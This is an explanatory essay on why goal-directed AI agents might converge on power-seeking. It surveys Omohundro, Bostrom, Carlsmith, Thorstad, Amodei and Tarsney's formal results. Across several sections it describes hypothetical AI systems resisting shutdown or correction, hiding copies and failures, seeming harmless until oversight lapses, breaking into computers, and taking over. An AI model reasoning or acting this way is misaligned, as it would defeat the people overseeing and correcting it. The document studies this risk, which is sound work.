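# Causes of instrumental convergence in goal-directed AI agents

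## What instrumental convergence is

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping their own goals unchanged. Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use it to predict how a capable machine would behave when nobody knows its final goals. They disagree about what causes the tendency. Some trace it to rational choice itself, some to the way the world is arranged or the difficulty of the tasks people set, some to training, and some to something that humans have and machines lack. A few doubt that the tendency is as strong or as general as is usually claimed.

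For example, four drivers leave the same town, each with a quarter of a tank of fuel and three hundred miles to go. One is going to a wedding, one is going to a job interview, one is delivering a piano, and one wants to see the sea. An observer who knows their fuel levels and distances, but not why they are travelling, can still predict that all four will stop for fuel.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an agent as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. The drivers are agents, and so, more loosely, is a language model that a developer has set up to plan and act with tools over many steps. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. Seeing the sea is a final goal, while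 getting fuel is an instrumental goal that the drivers share even though their destinations have nothing in common.

A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. The wedding guest might give arriving on time a 1, arriving late a 0.8 and breaking down on the motorway a 0. An expected utility maximizer always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. If driving straight on gives the guest a 60% chance of arriving on time and a 40% chance of breaking down, it is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Stopping for fuel makes the guest late for certain, which is worth 0.8, so a maximizer stops. If the guest is instead 95% sure that the tank will last, driving on is worth 0.95 and the same maximizer doesn't stop, even though fuel is still generally useful for getting to weddings.

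The argument for instrumental convergence does not depend on whether a machine can literally want anything. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, allows readers to take all talk of an AI system's goals, fears and beliefs as metaphor. An agentic system that can carry out complex plans will act as if it had them, which is what matters for prediction.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

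The first well-known statement of the idea is *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess, a goal he picked because it looks harmless.

Omohundro later gave a one-line argument for each drive in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), using the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is turned off, so it should try to stay on. More resources would help it play better, so it should try to get more of them. Changing its goal would mean less chess, so it should resist the change. It also has reason to want better algorithms, which would improve its play, and copies of itself, which could play too. The 2008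 paper also includes drives to use resources efficiently, to represent goals explicitly as a utility function, and to model one's own operation. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, gives the clearest reason for self-modelling. A system that makes a subtle, accidental change to its goal while rewriting its own code will behave badly by its present standards from then on, so it should understand itself before it starts rewriting.

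Four years after Omohundro's paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea in more general terms in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower may sometimes resist. People feel no such tug to file their tax returns; they file because not filing would bring trouble and get in the way of other things they want. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the corresponding mistake in its entry *Instrumental convergence*. Aeroplane passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere, but someone who notices that they all bought tickets might wrongly conclude that they enjoy buying them. Similarly, the argument would apply to an AI system without a survival instinct, as long as it had a goal and understood enough to see what serves that goal.

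Bostrom lists five instrumental goals, with qualifications that retellings often omit. The first is self-preservation. An agent that still exists later can still act for its goal, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. The second is what he calls goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged. An agent is more likely to work towards its present goal in the future if it still has that goal then. Bostrom thinks this reason is more basic than survival, at least for software, because a program that can copy itself freely has little reason to preserve any particular copy as long as something continues to pursue the goal. But an agent might gain by changing its goals, for instance by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake in a way that trading partners can verify.

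Cognitive enhancement, the third entry, helps because better reasoning leads to better decisions. But thinking takes time and resources, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much more intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example of an organism with little use for more intelligence is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its own brain. Better technology lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs. Resources are useful for much the same reason, and Bostrom argues that even a modest goal need not limit how many an agent can use. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to check that it really has 32, if it had no better use for them. But an agent that can't easily get resources, or that faces rivals of similar strength, may find that acquiring more isn't worth the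 effort.

Much of the later literature groups these goals under power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, though formal definitions are narrower and differ from one another. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep power. It includes avoiding shutdown, since an agent that no longer runs cannot bring about any outcomes. Tarsney observes that resources, information and improved thinking all make an agent better able to get what it wants.

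Some of the proposed convergent goals are disputed. Salib disputes that self-improvement is one. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute goal preservation in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and that an agent that drops a goal does not violate this requirement, because the requirement no longer applies to that goal. If they are right, rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, though an agent might still do so for other reasons.

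### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with a second claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could be extremely good at all of these and have no final goal except calculating the digits of pi.

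The argument for worrying about instrumental convergence needs the orthogonality thesis because convergence is a claim about a wide range of final goals. If intelligence reliably brought certain final goals with it, such as concern for other people, highly capable agents would have only a small, benign subset of the possible goals, and we could infer little about them from a prediction about most goals. They would also have their own reason to refuse harmful means. If the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't count on intelligence to bring such goals. As Tarsney puts it, training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good, or be intrinsically averse to power.

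One objection is that a truly intelligent being would grasp what is morally right and be moved by it. Bostrom does not deny that there may be moral facts that would move any fully rational agent. He answers that an agent could plan superbly without having whatever further faculty it takes to grasp such facts or respond to them, and that planning ability makes an agent powerful. That reply seems fair, but it limits the thesis to which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, leaving open how likely developers are to build each one. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow grants the thesis for the sake of argument, but notes that a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it could want.

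*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong and a weak reading of the orthogonality thesis as a claim about possibility. On the strong reading, more or less any intelligence level and final goal are compatible in any given environment. On the weak reading, more or less any such pair is compatible in at least one environment. The paper offers counterexamples to the strong reading but does not refute the weak one.

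### Useful goals and pursued goals

Bostrom's definition of a convergent instrumental value combines two claims. The first is that attaining such a value "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations. From this, Bostrom infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first claim Goal Realization (certain means would help with most goals) and the second Goal Pursuit (most agents will in fact pursue those means).

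Thorstad, a philosopher, illustrates the gap with his own case. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro had used the same crime to make the opposite point. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot wants money for chess books and tutors, and its harmless-looking goal leads it to break into computers and rob banks. Both have a use for the money, but the robot's utility function contains only chess. Thorstad can refrain from the robbery and still be rational, because maximizing expected utility will itself count against it if his utility function gives enough weight to other people's welfare.

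The inference can fail for reasons other than scruples. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it. An agent whose sole aim is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would likewise be foolish to stop and amass resources first, as would the wedding guest with almost enough fuel in the tank. Gallow thinks the word "incentivised" hides the problem because it can mean either that having something would be valuable to the agent or that pursuing it would be rational. Writers who have shown only that it would be valuable too easily conclude that the agent will pursue it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a similar gap in the case of self-preservation, where much stronger premises are needed to get from "staying on is useful"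 to the conclusion that shutting advanced systems down will be catastrophically hard.

Defenders of the inference sometimes reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources and technology so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so assuming the drawbacks are small means assuming something about the agent's desires, which orthogonality was supposed to rule out. A better defense, from Arbital, starts from the point that an instrumental strategy has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. Narrow strategies often fail this test. A strategy as general as "acquire resources" is harder to beat, because for most large goals it is difficult to think of a better plan that involves acquiring none.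 This supports instrumental convergence as a default, with exceptions for particular goals and situations, and it is most plausible for agents whose goals are large and open-ended.

Goal Realization is therefore easier to accept than Goal Pursuit, but predictions about what AI systems will do depend on Goal Pursuit. Arguments for catastrophe depend on a still stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents will pursue such means far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

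### Incentive, disposition and restraint

An agent may not pursue everything that is useful to it, so a question about the cause of instrumental convergence can be about any of three things: the incentive, the disposition to act on it, or restraint. A driver with a long way to go and little fuel has an incentive to get more. A driver who watches the gauge and stops at a petrol station also has the disposition to act on that incentive, which a distracted driver may lack. Restraint is whatever keeps most drivers from siphoning petrol out of a parked car when no station is near.

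The rational-choice account, which Tarsney defends in part, explains the incentive in terms of whether power would serve an agent whose final goals are unknown. It assumes the disposition by treating the agent as an expected utility maximizer. The option-counting account also explains the incentive, but in terms of how many outcomes an action leaves within reach. On a third view, the incentive comes from hard tasks, because most plans that would succeed at them involve dangerous steps. Turner replies in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that the world determines which plans are available and what each one requires, but the agent's disposition, meaning how it makes decisions, determines which plan it picks.

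Training may also explain a system's dispositions. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner argues that reward during training shapes a system's internal workings rather than simply giving it a goal, so what it pursues depends on how those workings turn out. The remaining two accounts deal mainly with restraint. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes (2025) argues that people hold back largely because they care what others would think of them, even when nobody is watching, and that future AI systems may lack any such motive. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) contrasts machines with humans on the basis of felt experience, saying that machines lack it and pursue the usual instrumental goals without the bodily motives that shape human ones.

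Several of these accounts could be true together. Power might be useful for nearly any goal, training might produce systems that seek power for that reason, and those systems might lack the social motives that restrain people. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, has an incentive to get money and nothing that counts against theft. The accounts compete when they explain the same thing differently, as rational choice and option-counting do for the incentive, or when one would leave another with nothing to explain. The details of training matter much less if any sufficiently rational agent will act on the incentive. But if training can produce highly capable systems that don't seek power even when it would be useful, then capability and incentive together are not enough to cause the tendency.

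## Why it is counted among the most serious risks from AI

Most of what people do for instrumental reasons, such as stopping for fuel, is harmless. Instrumental convergence becomes a grave risk only if an agent is capable enough to take power from people and has final goals that give it reason to do so. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out in six premises how this could lead to catastrophe. He gave each premise a probability so that readers could see which ones they doubted.

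### Carlsmith's six premises

The six premises are about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six estimates gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand the uses of power | 65% | 65% |
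| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
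| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The systems in the first premise outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world that accurately represents what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith's main doubt about the second premise was that collections of narrower systems might do the same work.

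The third and fourth premises use a narrower version of instrumental convergence than Bostrom's. Carlsmith expects that if a system of this kind plans strategically towards an objective its designers did not intend, it will by default also seek power in ways they did not intend, at least in some situations. In his example, an AI system runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, supplies only town A when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. That could do a lot of harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future. The system would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to work out how to get more electricity to town A, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid.

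Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could have exceptions. The grid system might plan cleverly for town A and never consider seizing power, perhaps because training had discouraged that line of thought. But it would understand its situation well enough to see that power would help, and would have to keep ignoring this. He calls this "a delicate dance", though he allows that it might be easy to train. He thought it would be very difficult to build a useful system that would not seek power in any physically possible situation. He was much less sure of this for a system that only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it actually meets, so he gave the third premise a probability of only 40%.

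Carlsmith gave the fourth premise 65% because he expected less responsible developers to deploy misaligned systems anyway and put pressure on the others to keep up. His estimate was lower than it would otherwise have been because smaller failures might alert people in time. The trillion dollars of damage in this premise is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the disempowerment in the fifth. The sixth premise concerns existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Carlsmith was nearly certain that permanent, unintended disempowerment would qualify, though he said he had not thought about this premise very much.

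Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gave his six premises yields 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. Low and high inputs moved the total between roughly 1% and 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He used the same figure in *Shorter version of report on existential risk* for the chance that he will live to see AI systems permanently disempower humanity. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. This newer figure has no 2070 deadline and does not depend on all six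 premises, so it isn't a simple update of the 5%.

The first two premises concern whether anyone will be able to build such systems and have a reason to. A reader who is certain of both can drop them from the product, which leaves 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%.

Some reviewers thought that dividing the argument into six steps lowered the final estimate, because people tend to assign some doubt to each step and the doubts multiply. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests asking instead how the world would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which makes it easier to see the many ways it could fail to get there. Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection and recast the argument in three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. But he had chosen those numbers to be consistent with the original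 ones, so the second result does not independently support the first.

### Indifference and resistance to correction

An AI agent that seeks power might work against the people trying to contain it, unlike most accidents. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to contain, but it isn't trying to spread and isn't more intelligent than the people containing it. A power-seeking agent might be trying to spread and might be more intelligent than they are. Engineers usually make a technology safe by finding out why it failed and fixing it. This method fails if the system has both a reason and the ability to hide the failure or block the repair.

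In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a new superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, that cares about perhaps millions of strange things and bears people no ill will. None of these things is best served by keeping today's humans happy, alive and free. The superintelligence has the usual instrumental reasons to survive and gather resources, and because some of its preferences are open-ended, it can always use more resources. It also has reason to stop people from building a second superintelligence, which might take a share of the resources or destroy the first. Since it can't control how soon people might build one, it may have to act early.

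Such a system would benefit from seeming harmless until people could no longer interfere. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might hide copies of itself and hire people for small, separate tasks that don't reveal its purpose. They don't think several superintelligences keeping one another in check would solve the problem, because a coalition that had already divided up the resources would have the same reason to keep newcomers out.

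Yudkowsky and Soares consider the danger from instrumental convergence so grave largely because it hardly depends on a system's final goals. If nearly all goals lead to the same behaviour, developers gain little by replacing one wrong goal with another that is slightly closer to the right one. Yudkowsky and Soares say "almost any goal" because a superintelligence that cared deeply about people is possible, but they doubt that developers using current methods could reliably produce one.

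Good behaviour after release would not be much reassurance either. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term objectives could cooperate while open power-seeking was too risky and stop when circumstances changed, for example if other misaligned systems had disrupted society enough to make success more likely.

### How confident its proponents are

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, gives the bluntest statement of the risk in *The Problem* (2024). It says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". *The Problem* argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely be goal-oriented and have the wrong goals, and that building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

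This forecast assumes that someone builds superintelligence, while Carlsmith's 5% also allows for the possibility that nobody builds the systems he describes. But even if his first two premises are granted, his numbers give only about 10%. Much of the remaining gap comes from different estimates of how likely developers are to get the goals right, or how likely people are to recover if they don't. MIRI expects little time for recovery. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to surpassing every human player in three days. A commenter on the forum copy of *The Problem* objected that the conclusion depends on very fast progress. If people had three years to work on near-human systems before those systems became clearly superintelligent, the commenter argued, the question of whether a takeover was likely would be much more complicated.

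Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In November 2026, he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" as humans do today, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or shortly after it.

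In his account, such systems could resist correction without winning a war. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him as saying that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the trouble came from the AI, a company or officials abusing their power.

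EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10% within one year and, if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, at nearly 50% within three. In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he also estimated a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. These estimates depend heavily on forecasts of how fast AI will improve. They show how seriously a leading researcher takes the risk of a takeover, but they are weak evidence that instrumental convergence in particular would cause one.

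### Whether ordinary misalignment goes far enough

Thorstad grants that developers may well deploy AI systems with goals nobody wanted. He doubts this is enough to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people want some money and influence, but almost nobody tries to gain permanent control over everyone else. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people would expect to fail, and partly because most find the prospect unappealing.

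In reply to the general point that people are not especially power-hungry, Carlsmith argues that few people devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, because they would probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI system far more capable than the people around it might find power that easy to get. This weakens the comparison with humans, but Thorstad can still answer that an agent might turn down even easily gained power if it cared enough about how taking it would affect others.

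An agent can care about something to a greater or lesser degree, and misalignment also comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that would give it no reason to overthrow anyone. Thorstad describes two errors large enough to give an agent such a reason. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent counts some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, an agent values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the badness of disempowerment.

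Suppose a well-designed agent would score human disempowerment at −1,000,000 and curing a disease at +100. It would not seize power to cure the disease. In catastrophic underweighting, a flaw in training leads the agent to score disempowerment at only −10, so seizing power scores +90 and the agent does it. Rapid swamping can happen even when the agent scores disempowerment correctly, because other gains can outweigh the penalty. If the agent values each paperclip at +1 and could use its new power to make ten million of them, seizing power scores +9,000,000.

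Those who expect errors of this size usually point to two faults in training. Developers may reward something that only roughly matches what they want, or a system may learn a goal that worked in training but goes wrong in new situations. Thorstad accepts that both happen, but says no known case comes close to this size and many involve very simple systems. One program trained to open chests with keys learned the goal of collecting keys and, where keys were plentiful, ignored the chests. He thinks a language model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake.

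Thorstad makes a similar point about a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this. It refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. Thorstad takes this as a sign that capable systems will not need people to spell out every exception to a goal.

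A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question may show that the model understood why a plan was wrong, but it is limited evidence of what an agent would do with real power. Carlsmith argues that understanding is not the main difficulty, since a highly capable system will need to understand what people want anyway. Developers also have to make it pursue those things for their own sake. He imagines agents trained to get bananas in an environment where success depends on understanding people. They might learn exactly what humans mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever humans rewarded it with bananas, while still caring only about bananas.

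The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe has both of the errors Thorstad describes. It gives people's welfare no weight, and it can always gain from more resources because its preferences are open-ended. If developers built that system, Thorstad's objection would not help. He questions whether developers are likely to build it, and examples of programs that hoard keys don't settle that.

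Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also stronger than Carlsmith's premises require. Thorstad defines it as a claim about a wide range of intelligent agents. Carlsmith's argument requires only that some deployed systems seek power and that their combined effect is large enough. If many developers build AI, a few might release badly misaligned systems even if most systems were harmless. The risk would then depend more on how developers build and release AI than on a tendency shared by nearly all agents.

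Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments, including several mathematical theorems, fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He adds that the current level of political concern calls for a correspondingly strong argument. A reader could accept this and still give catastrophe a 10% chance, because an unproven claim can be likely enough to worry about. But that reader would need a reason to choose 10% rather than 0.1%, and the usefulness of power isn't enough by itself to justify the higher estimate.

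### Amodei's doubts about the general argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the risk seriously but rejects the usual argument for it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to work much faster than everyone else. He thinks an AI equivalent would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the risk depends on whether it would. He considers it too optimistic to assume that AI systems will simply do what their developers trained them to do, because models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated.

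Amodei is equally unconvinced that AI systems must come to seek power. In the version of the argument he criticizes, developers train a model to achieve many different goals in many different environments. Gaining power helps with all of these goals, so the model learns a general tendency to seek it and carries that tendency into the real world. Amodei calls this "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" and says that its supporters mistake it for proof. In his experience, people who do not build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often such tidy stories turn out to be wrong.

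He thinks one of the most important hidden assumptions is that a model will have one narrow goal and pursue it by whatever means work best. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead absorb a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these rather than installing a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model does not have to work out the method from the goal alone.

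Amodei worries that training produces strange behaviour for many reasons, and that some of it will be persistent and destructive. A model might learn from science fiction that AI systems rebel, decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals, or conclude that it is in a video game which it wins by eliminating the other players. It could also acquire a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve. In that case, the model would seek power more as a final goal than as a means to other goals, so instrumental convergence would not be the cause. Amodei concludes that catastrophic misalignment is a real risk, but that nobody can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable.

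In a forum discussion of the essay, one defender of the general argument replied that instrumental convergence is a fact about powerful agents, and that today's models may not show it because they are not yet very powerful. The defender added that it helps explain behaviour in markets, biology and computer security. On this view, an AI system that never converged on seeking power would be too weak to do the things people most want from AI. Even if someone built a powerful enough system that did not seek power, someone else could build a stronger one that did.

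Another participant answered that a system can recognize an incentive without acting on it. A capable programming agent might see that taking over the world would slightly raise its chance of finishing some software, yet simply write the software, because training had shaped it to write code and not to maximize the probability that the code gets written. A person can likewise find an argument for seizing power logically sound and feel no inclination to act on it. The participant conceded that more ruthless systems might be more powerful, but said this was an argument about reckless developers, not the one Amodei was addressing.

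Amodei and his critics disagree about whether an AI system can become extremely capable without choosing its actions by searching for those that best achieve an outcome. Amodei's evidence comes from models less capable than the ones the argument is about. His critics rely on analogies to markets and evolution, where competition tends to eliminate those who pass up an advantage, but developers can reward a model for passing one up. The critics' claim that great capability requires power-seeking is also harder to defend, because a single highly capable system that doesn't seek power would refute it.

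### What the argument needs from a cause

An explanation of instrumental convergence bears most directly on Carlsmith's third premise, that it is difficult to build capable systems that don't seek power. If power-seeking came from a feature of training that developers could easily change, and the premise therefore deserved 10% instead of 40%, his overall risk estimate would fall from about 5% to 1.3%, with his other figures unchanged. If power-seeking came with capability itself, and developers could not remove one without the other, the premise would be close to certain and the estimate would rise to about 13%.

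To support the catastrophic conclusion, an account of the cause has to explain why an agent would value what power brings more than it minds the harm done in getting it, and why this would be true of the systems developers are likely to build. Explaining only why power is useful supports Goal Realization, which Thorstad and Amodei can both accept. The rational-choice account is the most ambitious candidate because, if it worked, it would apply to any agent that chose well, however its developers had trained it.

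## The view that it follows from rational choice

On the rational-choice account, an agent will tend to seek power if it cares how things turn out and chooses well. Tarsney developed the most general version of this account. Bostrom appealed to "a wide range of final goals" without explaining how to measure the range, and earlier mathematical results, including Alexander Turner's theorems, relied on specific assumptions about the agent's goals or surroundings. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which is open to dispute, and asks what an observer who knows almost nothing about its utility function could predict.

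### Decision trees and random agents

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice point, which may include choosing at random. Following a strategy gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls these probabilities together a lottery.

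Suppose a traveller will spend the weekend at the coast, in the mountains or in the city. We can write a lottery over these destinations as three probabilities, in that order. A ticket to the coast leads to only one lottery, (1, 0, 0). A regional pass at the same price, valid for the coast and the mountains, lets the traveller choose (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or, by choosing at random, any mixture of the two. If L(x) is the set of lotteries the traveller can reach after choosing x, then L(pass) contains everything in L(ticket) and more.

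An expected utility maximizer values a position by the best lottery it could get from there. A traveller who prefers the mountains gains from having the pass, but one who prefers the coast does not. To predict the choice without knowing the traveller's tastes, Tarsney imagines a "random agent", whose utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the utilities of the coast and the city gives an equally likely function. It gives every kind of utility function some chance of being drawn. It gives zero probability to an agent that values all outcomes equally, since such an agent would have no real goals. When two options tie, the random agent picks one at random.

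If the random traveller never likes two places equally, it prefers the mountains to the coast half the time, and then it buys the pass. The other half of the time it is indifferent about buying the pass, and buys it half of those times. Its overall chance of buying the pass is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

Tarsney defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for any ranking of positions, based on how a random agent chooses between a higher-ranked position and a lower-ranked one. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each of these must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

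### Four ways of having more power

Power in this framework is the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney gives four definitions of "wider". In the table, A and B are positions, and π is a relabelling of the outcomes, such as swapping "coast" and "city" wherever they appear.

| Definition | A gives more power than B if | Strongest kind of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | L(B) ⊂ L(A): A offers every lottery that B does, and others | Strict (Proposition 1) |
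| Interiority | L(B) lies in the interior of L(A): A offers every lottery that B does, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Absolute (Proposition 2) |
| Permuted inclusion | π(L(B)) ⊂ L(A): A includes B after some relabelling | Weak (Proposition 3) |
| Permuted interiority | π(L(B)) lies in the interior of L(A) | Strict (Proposition 4) |

The pass gives more power than the ticket by inclusion. Proposition 1 covers all such cases. An agent can't do worse in A than in B, because B's best lottery is also available in A. The rest of the proof shows that some agents do strictly better. With three outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle, and because an agent can mix its strategies, the lotteries it can reach form a shape with no dents or holes. If A offers a lottery outside B's shape, a straight line can separate that lottery from everything B offers. A utility function that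 increases across the line toward that lottery ranks it above all of B's, and so do slightly different utility functions. A random agent has some chance of having one of these functions and strictly preferring A. Since it never strictly prefers B and chooses at random when it is indifferent, it picks A more than half the time.

To illustrate interiority, suppose that an agent without money faces the lottery (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and that money would let it move up to ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. If the outcomes have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected utility is 0.5 without the money and 0.6 with it. Proposition 2 generalizes this. Because A has room on every side of the best lottery in B, the agent can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more and still be within A. Whatever its preferences, it will like the new lottery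 better than anything in B, unless it is indifferent among all the outcomes.

These results also apply to how much risk an agent would accept for power. If trying to get the money carries a probability p of the worst outcome, the attempt is worth (1 − p) × 0.6, which is more than 0.5 as long as p is below 1/6. Every agent with preferences among the outcomes would accept some risk for power in the interiority sense. Only some agents would accept any risk for power by inclusion, since an agent like the traveller who prefers the coast would risk nothing for the pass.

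Gallow warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then of course it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney agrees that the first two propositions are elementary, but his definitions don't refer to the agent's ends, so an observer can apply them without knowing those ends. They also cover several of the more specific goals that Omohundro and Bostrom proposed.

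Survival is the clearest case. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so it has only one lottery available. An agent that survives can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and can get others by acting. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* criticizes less formal versions of this argument on the grounds that staying on might serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. Tarsney's version avoids the objection because a utility function scores complete outcomes, combining everything the agent cares about in them.

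Free information also never removes a lottery from an agent's options and may add some. For example, a doctor choosing between two treatments can ignore a test result and prescribe the first treatment regardless, which gives the same lottery that was available without the test. Resources such as money, energy and computing power fit the interiority definition if they help whatever the goal, though Tarsney admits that this takes a good deal of idealization.

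Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so inclusion and interiority rarely apply exactly. The permuted definitions apply more widely because they don't depend on which outcomes an agent can bring about. Under permuted inclusion, a pass for the mountains and the city gives more power than a ticket to the coast, even though the pass doesn't cover the coast.

Permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent, because an extra lottery may not change which option any agent chooses. In Tarsney's counterexample, B leads to (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while A gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The third outcome always has probability 1/6, so the choice depends only on the other two. Agents that prefer the first outcome choose B, and agents that prefer the second choose A. There are equally many of each on average, so the extra lottery doesn't make agents more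 likely to choose A than B.

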